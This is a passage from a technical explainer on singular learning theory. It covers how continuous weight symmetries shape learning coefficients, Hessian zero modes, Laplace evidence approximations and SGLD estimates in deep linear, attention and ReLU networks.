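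Statisticians meet the same problem when they choose the rank of a regression. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) lists Aoyagi and Watanabe's values of the learning coefficient λ for five responses and three covariates. With three hidden dimensions, the model has 24 weights and a group of dimension 9, so subtracting the group's dimension and halving gives (24 − 9)/2 = 7.5. This equals λ when the true rank is 3, but for true ranks 2, 1 and 0, λ is only 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5.

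BIC therefore penalises the larger models too heavily, even after correction for the group, and in simulations it tends to choose ranks that are too small. A better penalty depends on the true rank, which is unknown, so the paper's criterion averages the approximate evidence over the possible true ranks.

### Products of more than two matrices

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L matrices in succession, with no nonlinear functions between them. Let its widths be H₀, …, H_L. One can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two neighbouring layers, so the group has dimension H₁² + … + H_(L−1)². Aoyagi found the exact global λ and m for every depth, every choice of widths and every rank of the true matrix. Her formula is long, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that its value for λ has a simple meaning:

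λ = ½ codim(W₀),

where W₀ is the set of solutions, and its codimension is d minus the dimension of its largest part. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because they always reach this upper bound from the tube argument. The equality also explains why these networks have only multiples of 1/2 as global coefficients, since a codimension is an integer. Their proof computes the codimension independently and then matches it to Aoyagi's formula, so it relies on her result for λ.

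When the true matrix has rank ρ, the codimension is the sum of two terms. The first, ρ(H₀ + H_L − ρ), is the dimension of the space of H_L × H₀ matrices of rank ρ. The second is the codimension for a target of zero after subtracting ρ from every width. If any layer has width ρ, the second term is zero and m = 1, as Aoyagi notes. Adding a bias vector to every layer raises λ by half the output width at any depth, because a change of variables merges all the biases into one output bias.

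For a network whose layers all have width 10, these results give the following values.

| Matrices L | d/2 | λ, true rank 10 | λ, target zero | m, target zero |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 250 | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| 10 | 500 | 50 | 27.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 27.5 | 101 |

When the target has full rank, every factor is invertible and the action is free. Each extra matrix adds 100 weights and 100 orbit dimensions, so λ stays at 50. When the target is zero, λ falls at first as depth increases. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that it levels off at H(H + 1)/4, where H is the width, once the network is at least as deep as it is wide.

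The multiplicity then continues to grow. Aoyagi's formula gives m = H(L − H) + 1 when L is at least H. For L = 20 and a million samples, λ log n is about 380 and (m − 1) log log n is about 263, so λ alone is a poor guide to the free energy. (The multiplicity formula that Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi print omits the final 1. For K = ½(ab)² it would give m = 1 instead of 2.)

For two matrices, the multiplicity equals the number of largest families of solutions, but this fails for longer products. For example, a product of four 2 × 2 matrices with a target of zero has six largest families but multiplicity m = 5.

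The order of the widths does not affect λ when the target is zero. Widths 2, 2, 3 give ten weights and widths 2, 3, 2 give twelve, but the solution set has codimension 4 in both cases, so λ = 2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found this surprising because reordering can change the number and dimensions of the families of solutions.

These are global coefficients. When the target is zero, the local coefficient at zero weights always equals the global one, although the orbit there is a single point. Multiplying all the weights of a solution by a small positive number gives another solution with the same local coefficient, as close to zero as desired. The coefficient at zero cannot exceed those of solutions arbitrarily close to it, so it is the smallest local coefficient.

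For other solutions, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expected the local coefficient to be half the local codimension, but left the proof to later work. All five rows of the attention table agree with this expectation. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) use local values of this kind, calculated from the ranks of partial products, to construct solutions with different known coefficients in a single deep linear network.

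## How do orbit directions show up in the Hessian?

At a minimum of the loss, every orbit direction is a zero mode, a direction in which the Hessian has eigenvalue zero. Away from a minimum, the curvature in an orbit direction can be positive or negative. The Hessian can also have zero modes that don't come from a continuous symmetry, so counting zero modes gives bounds on λ but only sometimes its exact value.

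### The Hessian identity

Let ξ(w) be the velocity that a generator of the symmetry gives to the weight vector w, such as (a, −b) for the two-weight rescaling. Since the gradient of an invariant loss is orthogonal to this velocity,

ξ(w) · ∇L(w) = 0

at every w. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) checks this in an image model with attention. During training, 0.00% of the gradient lay along joint rotations of the query and key matrices, which are a true symmetry. Rotations of the individual matrices, which are not, accounted for 23.80%, close to the share expected for a random direction.

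Differentiating the equation with respect to w gives

Hξ = −(Dξ)ᵀ∇L,

where H is the Hessian of L and Dξ is the matrix of partial derivatives of ξ. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, credit this identity to *Neural Mechanics* (2020), a paper on how symmetries constrain training. At a critical point ∇L is zero, so Hξ = 0. An orbit of dimension k has k independent directions of this kind, so the Hessian has at least k zero modes there.

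Elsewhere the right-hand side is usually not zero. Translations are an exception because ξ is the same vector at every w, so Dξ = 0 and ξ is a zero mode of the Hessian throughout training. In a common example from Zhao and colleagues, adding the same vector to every row of the matrix that feeds a softmax leaves the output unchanged.

### Curvature on and off the solution curve

For L = ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). On the solution curve ab = 1, its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

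Both points compute the same function, and the Hessian has rank 1 and λ = 1/2 at both. More generally, if a linear symmetry moves w to gw, then

H(w) = gᵀH(gw)g.

This relation preserves the rank and the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. It preserves the eigenvalues themselves if g is orthogonal, but usually not otherwise. The largest eigenvalue of this network's Hessian can take any value from 2 upwards, depending only on the position along the orbit.

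At the point (1.1, 1.1), training has not converged and ab = 1.21. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 2.63 and −0.21, and the negative one belongs to the orbit direction (1, −1). The loss is constant along the orbit, but the Hessian measures how it changes along the straight line tangent to the orbit. Points on this line, (1.1 + s, 1.1 − s), have product 1.21 − s², which is closer to the target of 1, so the loss falls. At (0.9, 0.9) the product is already too small, so the same movement raises the loss, and the orbit direction has eigenvalue 0.19.

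The sign of the curvature along an orbit's tangent also depends on how the orbit bends. Kühn and Rosenow use the loss (x² + y² − 1)², whose orbits are circles around the origin. Moving along a tangent line increases the distance from the origin, which raises the loss outside the solution circle and lowers it inside, so the curvature is positive outside and negative inside. At (1.1, 0) it is 0.84.

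The Gauss–Newton matrix F avoids this problem. The Hessian H is the sum of F, which uses only first derivatives of the network's function, and a residual that contains its second derivatives. Kühn and Rosenow point out that a symmetry of the function gives Fξ = 0 at every weight vector. In the two-weight network, F has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). At (1.1, 1.1) its eigenvalues are 2.42 and 0, and adding the residual changes them by 0.21 and −0.21. F is therefore the better matrix for finding orbit directions in a network that has not fully converged. At a solution of a realisable problem, F and H are equal.

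### Bounds on λ from the number of zero modes

Let R be the rank of the Hessian at a minimum, so that it has d − R zero modes. Then

R/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d − k)/2.

The symmetry theorem gives the upper bound. The lower bound follows from the splitting lemma. *A numerical approach to some basic theorems in singularity theory* (2012) gives a version of this lemma with explicit error bounds. In suitable coordinates near the minimum, the lemma splits K into a sum of R squares and a non-negative function g of the other d − R coordinates. If K < ε, each of the R coordinates that appear as squares has absolute value less than ε^(1/2), while the others stay in a bounded box. The volume V(ε) is therefore at most a constant times ε^(R/2), so λ is at least R/2.

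If the Hessian has exactly k zero eigenvalues, then R = d − k, the two bounds coincide, and λ = (d − k)/2. To test this numerically at a particular minimum, one can calculate k from the architecture and the ranks of the weight matrices, then check whether the Hessian has k zero eigenvalues.

If there are extra zero modes, λ depends on g. It equals R/2 if all the extra directions are flat. Otherwise it can be as high as (d − k + R)/4, the sharper upper bound for a rank-deficient quotient.

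The solutions of the small attention head with E = 4 and h = 2 show how far these bounds determine λ.

| Solution | Zero modes | k | R/2 | (d − k + R)/4 | λ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| both factors of full rank | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| W_K alone of rank 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| balanced, both factors of rank 1 | 9 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| W_K alone zero | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| both factors zero | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |

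Where W_K alone has rank 1, the loss is flat along the two extra zero modes, and λ equals the lower bound. At the balanced solution, the loss grows at fourth order along the six extra zero modes, and λ equals the upper bound. All of these directions have eigenvalue zero, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the Hessian. *Symmetries and Singularities* makes the same point about the balanced solution, where first-order analysis finds the directions with quadratic curvature but does not determine λ. Finding λ requires higher-order terms of the loss.

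### Weight decay and a fixed prior

Weight decay adds (μ/2)|w|² to the loss per sample. For the two-weight network the regularised loss is

½(ab − 1)² + (μ/2)(a² + b²).

For μ between 0 and 1, the regularised loss has two minima, at a = b = ±(1 − μ)^(1/2). At each minimum, the Hessian has diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries 1 − 2μ. Its eigenvalues are 2 − 2μ in the direction (1, 1) and 2μ in the orbit direction (1, −1). Both are positive, so the Hessian is positive definite and λ is 1 instead of 1/2.

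Half of the eigenvalue 2μ comes directly from the penalty, and the other half comes from the original loss. Weight decay leaves the product at ab = 1 − μ, just short of the target, so the original loss still has a non-zero gradient and curvature 1 − ab = μ along the orbit. A calculation with the Gauss–Newton matrix omits this curvature and gives μ instead of 2μ.

A fixed Gaussian prior proportional to exp(−(γ/2)|w|²) is equivalent to weight decay with μ = γ/n. The Hessian of the total loss over n samples then has eigenvalues of about 2n and 2γ. Only the first grows with n, so λ is still 1/2.

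Even with a fixed μ, the change in λ has little effect at small sample sizes. For μ = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 samples, the total curvature along the orbit is only 0.2, which hardly confines the weights. The orbit direction starts to behave like an ordinary parameter only when n is well above 1/μ, which is 10,000 here.

Weight decay preserves orthogonal symmetries exactly, but it breaks all the rescaling symmetries of a ReLU network. Zhao and colleagues describe radial networks, whose activation rescales the whole vector of hidden units by a function of its length. Orthogonal matrices commute with this activation, so a radial network with h hidden units keeps all h(h − 1)/2 dimensions of orthogonal symmetry under weight decay.

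With regularisation, an attention head keeps only the orthogonal part of each GL(h) symmetry. In GPT-2 small with full-rank attention matrices, this reduces the orbit dimension from 1,179,648 to 580,608 and raises the upper bound on λ by 299,520.

With some symmetries, the regularised loss has no minimum. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's input over a batch of examples, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive number doesn't change the output. Shrinking these weights therefore always lowers the penalty without changing the function.

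### Measured spectra

Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many more close to zero. Kühn and Rosenow separated exact symmetry modes from other small eigenvalues in a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs. They drew its 460 weights at random and used the network's own outputs as targets, which makes those weights an exact global minimum. The activation leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε, so the network is linear at ε = 0 and a ReLU network at ε = 1.

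At ε = 0, inserting any invertible 20 × 20 matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the network's function unchanged. This symmetry gives the Hessian 400 zero eigenvalues and leaves 60 positive ones. For positive ε, only the 20 rescalings of hidden units remain exact symmetries. Their eigenvalues stayed at zero, while almost all of the other 380 rose in proportion to ε².

The square arises because the activation equals (1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the cross terms average to zero. The Hessian is therefore (1 − ε/2)² times that of the linear network plus (ε/2)² times that of a network with absolute-value units. The first term is zero in the 400 directions, so only the second remains.

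For the linear network, λ is 60/2 = 30. If the other 380 eigenvalues are all positive for ε > 0, as the measurements suggest, λ jumps to (460 − 20)/2 = 220, however small ε is. The free energy reflects this value only when n is large compared with the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue. At smaller n, many of the nearly flat directions have almost the same effect as orbit directions.

Kühn and Rosenow also trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10 images, rescaled so that 100 input directions had equal variance and the rest had much less. A linear network with the same weights would then have 900 weight directions of substantial curvature. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors of the trained network's Hessian covered about 95% of these 900 directions. The remaining eigenvectors therefore lie almost entirely in the other 409,980 directions, most of which are symmetries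 of the linear network.

Very few of those directions are symmetries of the trained network. The network has 256 hidden units that can be rescaled, and the softmax shifts add another 128 dimensions, so k is 384 if every unit is active. These exact symmetries account for about one dimension per thousand weights and lower the upper bound on λ by 192, from 205,440 to 205,248. The experiment did not resolve these directions individually, because it computed only the leading eigenvectors and training did not end at an exact critical point.

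Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, finds large sets of exact zero modes that weight symmetries do not explain. He studies three-layer ReLU networks that classify points from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The large group of near-zero eigenvalues persists when there are more samples than parameters, and also for the population loss, so it is not caused by a shortage of data.

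His explanation combines symmetries of the data with changes to the weights. For example, if two classes are centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged, and swapping the matching columns of the first weight matrix restores the network's output. This swap is discrete, so it creates no continuous orbit and does not change k. Such symmetries can still force many eigenvalues to be equal, including a large group at zero.

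They hold exactly only in a slightly modified network. In the two-class case, when Arjevani removes the last layer's bias, all the non-zero eigenvalues come in equal pairs. Restoring the bias splits some of the pairs but leaves the large group of zero eigenvalues unchanged. For the minima he analyses with fifteen classes, only 29 eigenvalues of the modified network are not close to zero.

A small positive eigenvalue of the Hessian H and an exact zero eigenvalue contribute different amounts to the learning coefficient λ, but rounding error can make them indistinguishable in a computed spectrum. If the symmetry is known, one can instead calculate Hξ directly, where ξ is a tangent vector to the orbit, and check that it is zero.

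### Laplace approximation along an orbit

The Laplace approximation estimates a network's evidence from the curvature at one trained weight vector. With the Gaussian prior above, the approximate log evidence is, up to a constant,

log p(data | w) − ½ log det(C + γI) + (d/2) log γ − (γ/2)|w|²,

where C is the curvature of the total loss, usually n times the Gauss–Newton matrix. For a fixed γ, the penalty grows like (R/2) log n, because zero modes add nothing to it, as in Rao's linear regression.

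The approximation therefore uses the lower bound R/2 in place of λ. This is correct when the quotient is regular. At the balanced solution of the small attention head, however, it would give 3.5 instead of 5.

Even when the coefficient of log n is right, the constant term changes along the orbit. For the two-weight network with n = 1,000 and γ = 1, the determinant and norm terms sum to −4.80 at (1, 1) and −55.76 at (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function and the exact evidence is a single number. Most of the difference comes from the prior's penalty on |w|², and about 2 of it comes from the curvature.

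In practice, people often choose γ by maximising the approximate evidence. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, derive the best value for a two-weight ReLU network. For large n it is close to 1/(a² + b²), which is 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). Using these values reduces the difference in log evidence from about 51 to 3.9.

Pal and Rai measured the effect in a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on 60,000 images of clothing. They made 20 copies by randomly rescaling the hidden units, which changed the outputs only by rounding error. Between copies, the log evidence varied by 34,700, the chosen γ varied by a factor of 4.1, and predicted class probabilities differed by up to 0.26. By comparison, the 128 rescaling directions reduce the complexity term by 64 log 60,000, or about 700, relative to a regular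 model of the same size.

Variation of this size can change which model has the higher evidence. Pal and Rai compared networks with hidden layers of width 64 and 128 on CIFAR-10. When they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one only slightly, the model with the higher evidence changed from the narrower to the wider network in all 400 comparisons.

Their remedy is a form of gauge fixing. Before applying the approximation, they rescale each hidden unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights satisfy a chosen balance condition, and place the Gaussian prior at that point. In the clothing experiment, this reduced the variation in log evidence between copies to less than 0.02.

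The choice of balance condition still matters, because each one corresponds to a different prior. The log evidence ranged from about −47,000 to −59,400 across the five conditions Pal and Rai tried. They also state that their method does not correct the singular asymptotics of the evidence, so extra zero modes can still make the method's coefficient of log n too small.

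## What does an SGLD estimate do with orbit directions?

People usually estimate the local learning coefficient of a trained network by sampling weights near the solution and measuring how far the loss rises. An orbit direction adds nothing to this estimate, because the loss does not rise along it. But a direction with weak positive curvature can also add almost nothing, so a low estimate is not evidence of a symmetry.

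### The estimator

Lau and colleagues sample weights with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²), where β = 1/log n,

and define the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*)).

The term with γ is a localising pull that keeps the samples near the solution w\*. For n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,086.

The volume law explains why this recovers λ if we ignore the pull and the sampling noise in the training loss. If the volume with K < ε is proportional to ε^λ, the sampled values of K have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. If the multiplicity m is above 1, the estimate is lower than λ by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ). For K = ½(ab)² with both weights between −1 and 1, λ is 1/2, but the estimate is about 0.38 at nβ = 1,086.

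Setting β = 1/log n controls the noise from using training data. The random error is then of order (λ/log n)^(1/2), which shrinks slowly as n grows. Watanabe's proof requires a compact region around w\*, and a Gaussian pull does not provide one. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the proof to later work.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, produces the samples with noisy minibatch gradient steps. Starting from w\*, each step is

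w_(t+1) = w_t − (η/2)[nβ∇L_M(w_t) + γ(w_t − w\*)] + √η ζ_t,

where L_M is the average loss on M randomly chosen examples, η is the step size and ζ_t is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.

### The contribution of one direction

Suppose the loss rises by ½cx² when the weights move a distance x in some direction. The sampling density in that direction is then proportional to exp(−½(nβc + γ)x²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβc + γ). The average rise in loss is c/2 times this variance, so the direction adds

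½ · nβc/(nβc + γ)

to the estimate. This is zero for an orbit direction, where c = 0, and close to 1/2 for a stiff direction, where nβc is much larger than γ. The table gives values for n = 10,000, including one for a direction in which the loss rises like x⁴.

| Rise in loss | Contribution at γ = 1 | Contribution at γ = 100 | Contribution to λ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none (orbit direction) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
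| ½cx² with c = 0.001 | 0.260 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| ½cx² with c = 2 | 0.4998 | 0.478 | 0.5 |
| x⁴ | 0.247 | 0.099 | 0.25 |

The two-weight network with K = ½(ab − 1)² has curvatures 2 and 0 at (1, 1), so its estimate at γ = 1 is 0.4998. The direction with c = 0.001 misleadingly looks like a fourth-order direction at γ = 1 and is almost indistinguishable from an orbit direction at γ = 100. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, since a strong pull can overwhelm the gradient of the loss.

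### Movement along the orbit

A continuous weight symmetry preserves the loss of every single example, so minibatch gradients are orthogonal to the orbit too. Only the injected noise and the pull move the weights along it. On a straight orbit, the displacement s follows

s_(t+1) = (1 − ηγ/2)s_t + √η ζ_t.

Along an orbit direction, the chain takes about 2/(ηγ) steps to become nearly independent of its starting point. In the largest experiments by Lau and colleagues, η was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and γ was 1, so this would take 100 million steps. Their chains ran for 50,000 steps, so the typical displacement along an orbit direction would be 0.03, compared with 1 for a fully mixed chain.

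Slow mixing along the orbit hardly biases the estimate, because the loss is the same everywhere on the orbit. It does matter in directions with weak curvature. After T small steps from w\*, such a direction contributes only a fraction 1 − exp(−η(nβc + γ)T) of its final value. With a million training samples, a direction with c = 0.001 should contribute 0.49, but it contributes about 0.035 after 50,000 steps of this size. A chain that is too short therefore makes weakly curved directions look like orbit directions. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss stops rising, and they discard all earlier draws.

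Orbits are often curved. In the two-weight network, a fully mixed chain with γ = 1 moves far enough along the hyperbola ab = 1 to leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Averaging over the hyperbola still gives an estimate within 0.001 of 1/2, because the excess loss depends only on u = ab, and the pull changes the distribution of u only slightly at each position along the hyperbola.

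That calculation assumes exact sampling. A finite step along the tangent leaves the curve, although at (1, 1) a step of length s raises the loss by only s⁴/8. The error can be larger if the chain moves to a part of the orbit where the loss has greater curvature across the orbit. This curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and 9.1 at (3, 1/3), so a step size that is safe at the start may later be too large.

### Limits on the step size

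In a direction of curvature c, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − η(nβc + γ)/2 before adding noise. The chain is stable only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η(nβc + γ) < 4.

Below the limit, the variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − η(nβc + γ)/4). If η(nβc + γ) = 1, a stiff direction contributes 0.67 instead of 0.5. Orbit directions still contribute nothing, so this error comes only from the directions that contribute to λ.

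Minibatch noise adds to the overestimate. If the model describes the data correctly, the gradient of one example's loss in this direction has variance c, and the noise raises the contribution by a fraction of about ηnβc · nβ/(4M). For n = 10,000, c = 2, M = 100 and η = 10⁻⁵, the noise adds about 6% and the finite step about 0.5%.

Lau and colleagues recommend checking the step size with a formula from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA. That algorithm accepts or rejects each proposed step so that the long-run distribution is exact. They compute the acceptance probability without rejecting anything, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower value calls for a smaller step, and a higher one allows a larger step. (Their appendix gives these two adjustments the wrong way round.)

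Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. The two estimates agreed almost exactly at every sample size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

### Why a rescaled network needs preconditioning

Suppose two adjacent layers of a ReLU network each contain a direction with curvature c = 2, and each direction involves only its own layer's weights. Dividing the first layer's weights by 100 and multiplying the second layer's by 100 leaves the function unchanged but changes the curvatures to 20,000 and 0.0002.

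With n = 10,000 and γ = 1, the step size η must now be below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ because of the stiff direction. At that step size, the weakly curved direction takes about nine million steps to settle. Even then it contributes only 0.09 instead of 0.4998, because the pull from γ is stronger than the curvature. Plain SGLD with a fixed γ gives different estimates at the two points, even though they have the same λ.

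Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. If the rescaling multiplies a weight by r, its step size must be multiplied by r², which multiplies the noise by r. The chain in the rescaled network then follows the original chain exactly if the pull on that weight is also divided by r². Changing only the step sizes restores the chain's speed, but the pull still favours different functions at different points of the orbit.

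Furman and Lau tested whether the estimated coefficient is invariant to rescaling in a small ReLU network. They rescaled two adjacent layers by a factor α, varied α over eight orders of magnitude, and set the preconditioner by hand from the known value of α. The estimate stayed the same up to statistical error, and repeated runs differed little. (The paper prints the preconditioner's exponents the wrong way round for the rescaling it defines.) Lau and colleagues also ran an experiment to verify this invariance.

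This result shows that a suitable sampler can give consistent estimates along an orbit on which the largest Hessian eigenvalue changes enormously. It doesn't show whether those estimates are correct, because Furman and Lau had no exact coefficient to compare them with. In a trained network nobody knows the right α, so the sampler has to estimate the preconditioner from the gradients. A preconditioner with one number per weight can undo a rescaling of individual units, but it usually can't undo the general invertible matrices that act on an attention head.

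### Deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights

Aoyagi's formula gives the exact global learning coefficients of deep linear networks, so SGLD estimates can be checked against them. These networks are also a demanding test of how SGLD handles orbit directions, because small errors add up over so many of them. Ten square matrices of width 3,000 contain 90 million weights. If every matrix has full rank, 81 million dimensions lie along the orbit and λ is 4.5 million. Overestimating the contribution of each orbit direction by 0.06 would more than double the estimate.

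Furman and Lau generated random networks of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, with up to 40 hidden layers. They used about 100 networks for most sizes and 54 for the largest. Each weight matrix had a one-half chance of being given a random reduced rank, so many solutions had extra flat directions as well as orbits. The datasets had 100,000 or a million samples, and each estimate used the final 10% of the chain. The later version of Lau and colleagues' paper includes the same experiments.

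The estimates were close to the exact coefficients at all sizes. They remained accurate when the chain started from a network trained by gradient descent instead of from a known solution. Some chains diverged and gave no estimate.

These tests compared local estimates with global coefficients. A randomly generated solution can have a local coefficient larger than the global one, as some solutions of the small attention head do.

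### Exact local tests of five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity with their constructed solutions, whose exact local coefficients they had calculated. They started from matrices of zeros and ones and multiplied them by random invertible matrices and their inverses. Between layers, this moves the solution along its orbit. At the input and output, it changes the target but not the coefficient. The singular values of the random matrices were between 0.61 and 1.65, so this benchmark covers a much shorter stretch of each orbit than the ReLU rescaling experiment.

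The experiments compared plain SGLD with four other samplers, including two that adjust each weight's step size using past gradients. RMSPropSGLD divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size, and AdamSGLD also uses a running average of the gradients. Each test used a million samples, 50,000 steps and γ = 1.

On the most degenerate solutions of networks with about 10 million weights, the two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the others, and their estimates varied less. Plain SGLD could also reach an average error near zero at some step sizes, but many of its chains diverged there. The adaptive samplers still did best at 100 million weights, by a smaller margin. At 100,000 weights the differences were less clear.

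The ranking changed on networks of up to about 10,000 weights, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could also calculate coefficients at less degenerate solutions. The adaptive samplers' estimates were systematically too high at these solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate there but too low at the most degenerate solutions. Two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT, did best across both kinds of solution.

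Multiplicity is not the main reason the SGLD estimates are low. In these small networks, Aoyagi's formula gives m ≤ 7 at the most degenerate solutions, so the correction (m − 1)/log(nβ) is at most 0.54, while the learning coefficients are at least 7.5.

Hitchcock and Hoogland emphasise that there is no theoretical explanation for why any of these samplers works. Existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly far from the solution. The loss of a deep linear network with N matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast if N is at least 2. Langevin sampling with fixed steps can diverge on such losses, even with exact gradients. The experiments succeeded because most chains stayed near w\* long enough to give useful averages.

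Accurate results on deep linear networks also don't show that a sampler can correctly measure a learning coefficient below half the codimension of the solution set. The coefficients of these networks never fall that low, though that of b aᵖ xᵖ can.

### Estimates at trained weights

A trained network is rarely at an exact minimum of the loss used for sampling. When Lau and colleagues studied ResNet18 image classifiers trained with weight decay, they left the penalty out of the sampling loss. The orbit directions therefore stayed flat, but the trained weights did not minimise the sampling loss.

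The two-weight network shows how large the error can be. Weight decay of strength μ stops training at ab = 1 − μ, where the original loss is ½μ² above its minimum. The estimate falls from about 0.5 to about 0.5 − ½nβμ². With nβ = 1,086, it is 0.45 for μ = 0.01 and −0.86 for μ = 0.05. Lau and colleagues sometimes obtained negative estimates, which they attribute to chains that reached a lower loss than the starting point.

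They had no exact learning coefficient for ResNet18, so they compared estimates from networks that differed in one training setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. All the networks had the same architecture, so the number of orbit dimensions cannot explain the differences in the estimates unless training also changed the stabilisers.

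Hitchcock and Hoogland also tracked individual attention heads in a four-layer language model. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not. If the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong value. This experiment had no exact coefficient to compare the estimates with, so it tests only their stability.

### Do the estimates measure a singularity?

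The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob regards the estimate as a useful measurement but argues that, on realistic networks, it usually isn't the exponent of a singularity. His main example, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, is a network with 128 hidden units and no biases,

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

with normally distributed inputs and a true function of zero. Setting every b_i to zero gives a 128-dimensional set of solutions among 256 weights. By the tube argument λ is at most 64, and Vaintrob takes 64 as the exact value.

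He then writes the network's function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for normally distributed inputs. The coefficients of the higher polynomials shrink so quickly that only about (log n)² of them noticeably affect the loss at sample size n, which limits the estimate to roughly (log n)². Vaintrob concludes that the estimate could reach 64 only with an astronomically large dataset. In his sampling experiment, it grew roughly as (log n)², although he warns that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable.

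However, the true coefficient is far below 64, as a new calculation shows. Choose a whole number j and restrict every b_i to a size of at most ε^(1/(4j+2)). Terms of degree 2j + 1 or higher in the expansion of tanh then add at most a constant times ε to the loss. Each of the j lower odd degrees gives one linear condition on the a_i. Multiplying the volume of the permitted b_i by the fraction of the a_i that meet these conditions gives a volume with exponent

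(128 + j² + j)/(4j + 2).

Taking j = 0 recovers the bound of 64. The bound is smallest at j = 11, which gives λ ≤ 260/46 ≈ 5.65. The theory therefore predicts an estimate far below 64 even with unlimited data, and Vaintrob's calculation of the required dataset size no longer applies. His concern about slow convergence remains reasonable, because the b_i in the j = 11 region shrink only like ε^(1/46) and are still as large as 0.74 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

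The problem also depends on the activation function. With ReLU units and both positive and negative b_i, the function is a multiple of ReLU(x) plus a multiple of ReLU(−x). At a typical solution the loss is a sum of two squares, so the local coefficient is 1 at any width. The loss rises steeply in both directions, and the estimate can reach this value with an ordinary dataset.

A companion text, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that exact singularities are fragile because a small mismatch between an idealised loss and the real one usually removes them. One example is factorising a weight matrix into two smaller ones. The singular values of trained matrices often decay gradually as a power law. Treating the many small values as exactly zero gives the wrong growth of the free energy, because they still matter at finite n.

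This argument does not apply to orbit directions, because the loss is constant along each orbit whatever the data or target. According to the companion text, architectural symmetries give exact corrections, but these are small compared with the degeneracy that sampling reveals. The count for GPT-2 small supports this, since its known symmetries lower the bound on λ by only about 1%.

The deep linear results do not settle the dispute, because Vaintrob already accepts the singular description for highly symmetric tasks on linear models. Repeating an estimate at several values of nβ is a more direct test. At γ = 1, when nβ rises tenfold from 1,086, the contribution of an orbit direction stays at 0 and that of a fourth-order direction stays near 0.25, but that of the direction with c = 0.001 rises from 0.26 to 0.46. An estimate that keeps rising with nβ, as Vaintrob's did, has not yet reached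 the limiting exponent.

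## Does the reduction favour some solutions over others?

A symmetry whose orbits have the same dimension k at every solution does not favour any of them. It lowers the upper bound on each learning coefficient by k/2, so the reduction cancels when we compare two solutions. Only degeneracies that some solutions have and others lack can favour one solution over another.

### Two solutions with equal loss

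If two solutions have the same training loss and multiplicity but different local coefficients λ₁ and λ₂, their free energies differ by (λ₁ − λ₂) log n plus a bounded remainder. The neighbourhood of the solution with the smaller coefficient therefore holds more of the posterior probability as n grows.

The two solutions must have equal training losses, not just equal population losses. If two different functions have the same population loss, their total training losses typically differ by order √n, which grows faster than log n. If both solutions compute the same function, their training losses are equal.

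Two points on one orbit always have the same λ and m. For two solutions on different orbits, consider the functions

2 + ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) and ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x).

The two expressions are equal for every x. Each comes from a network with two hidden units and seven weights: an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight for each unit, plus an output bias. No rescaling or permutation turns one solution into the other, because rescaling by a positive factor cannot reverse the side on which a unit is active.

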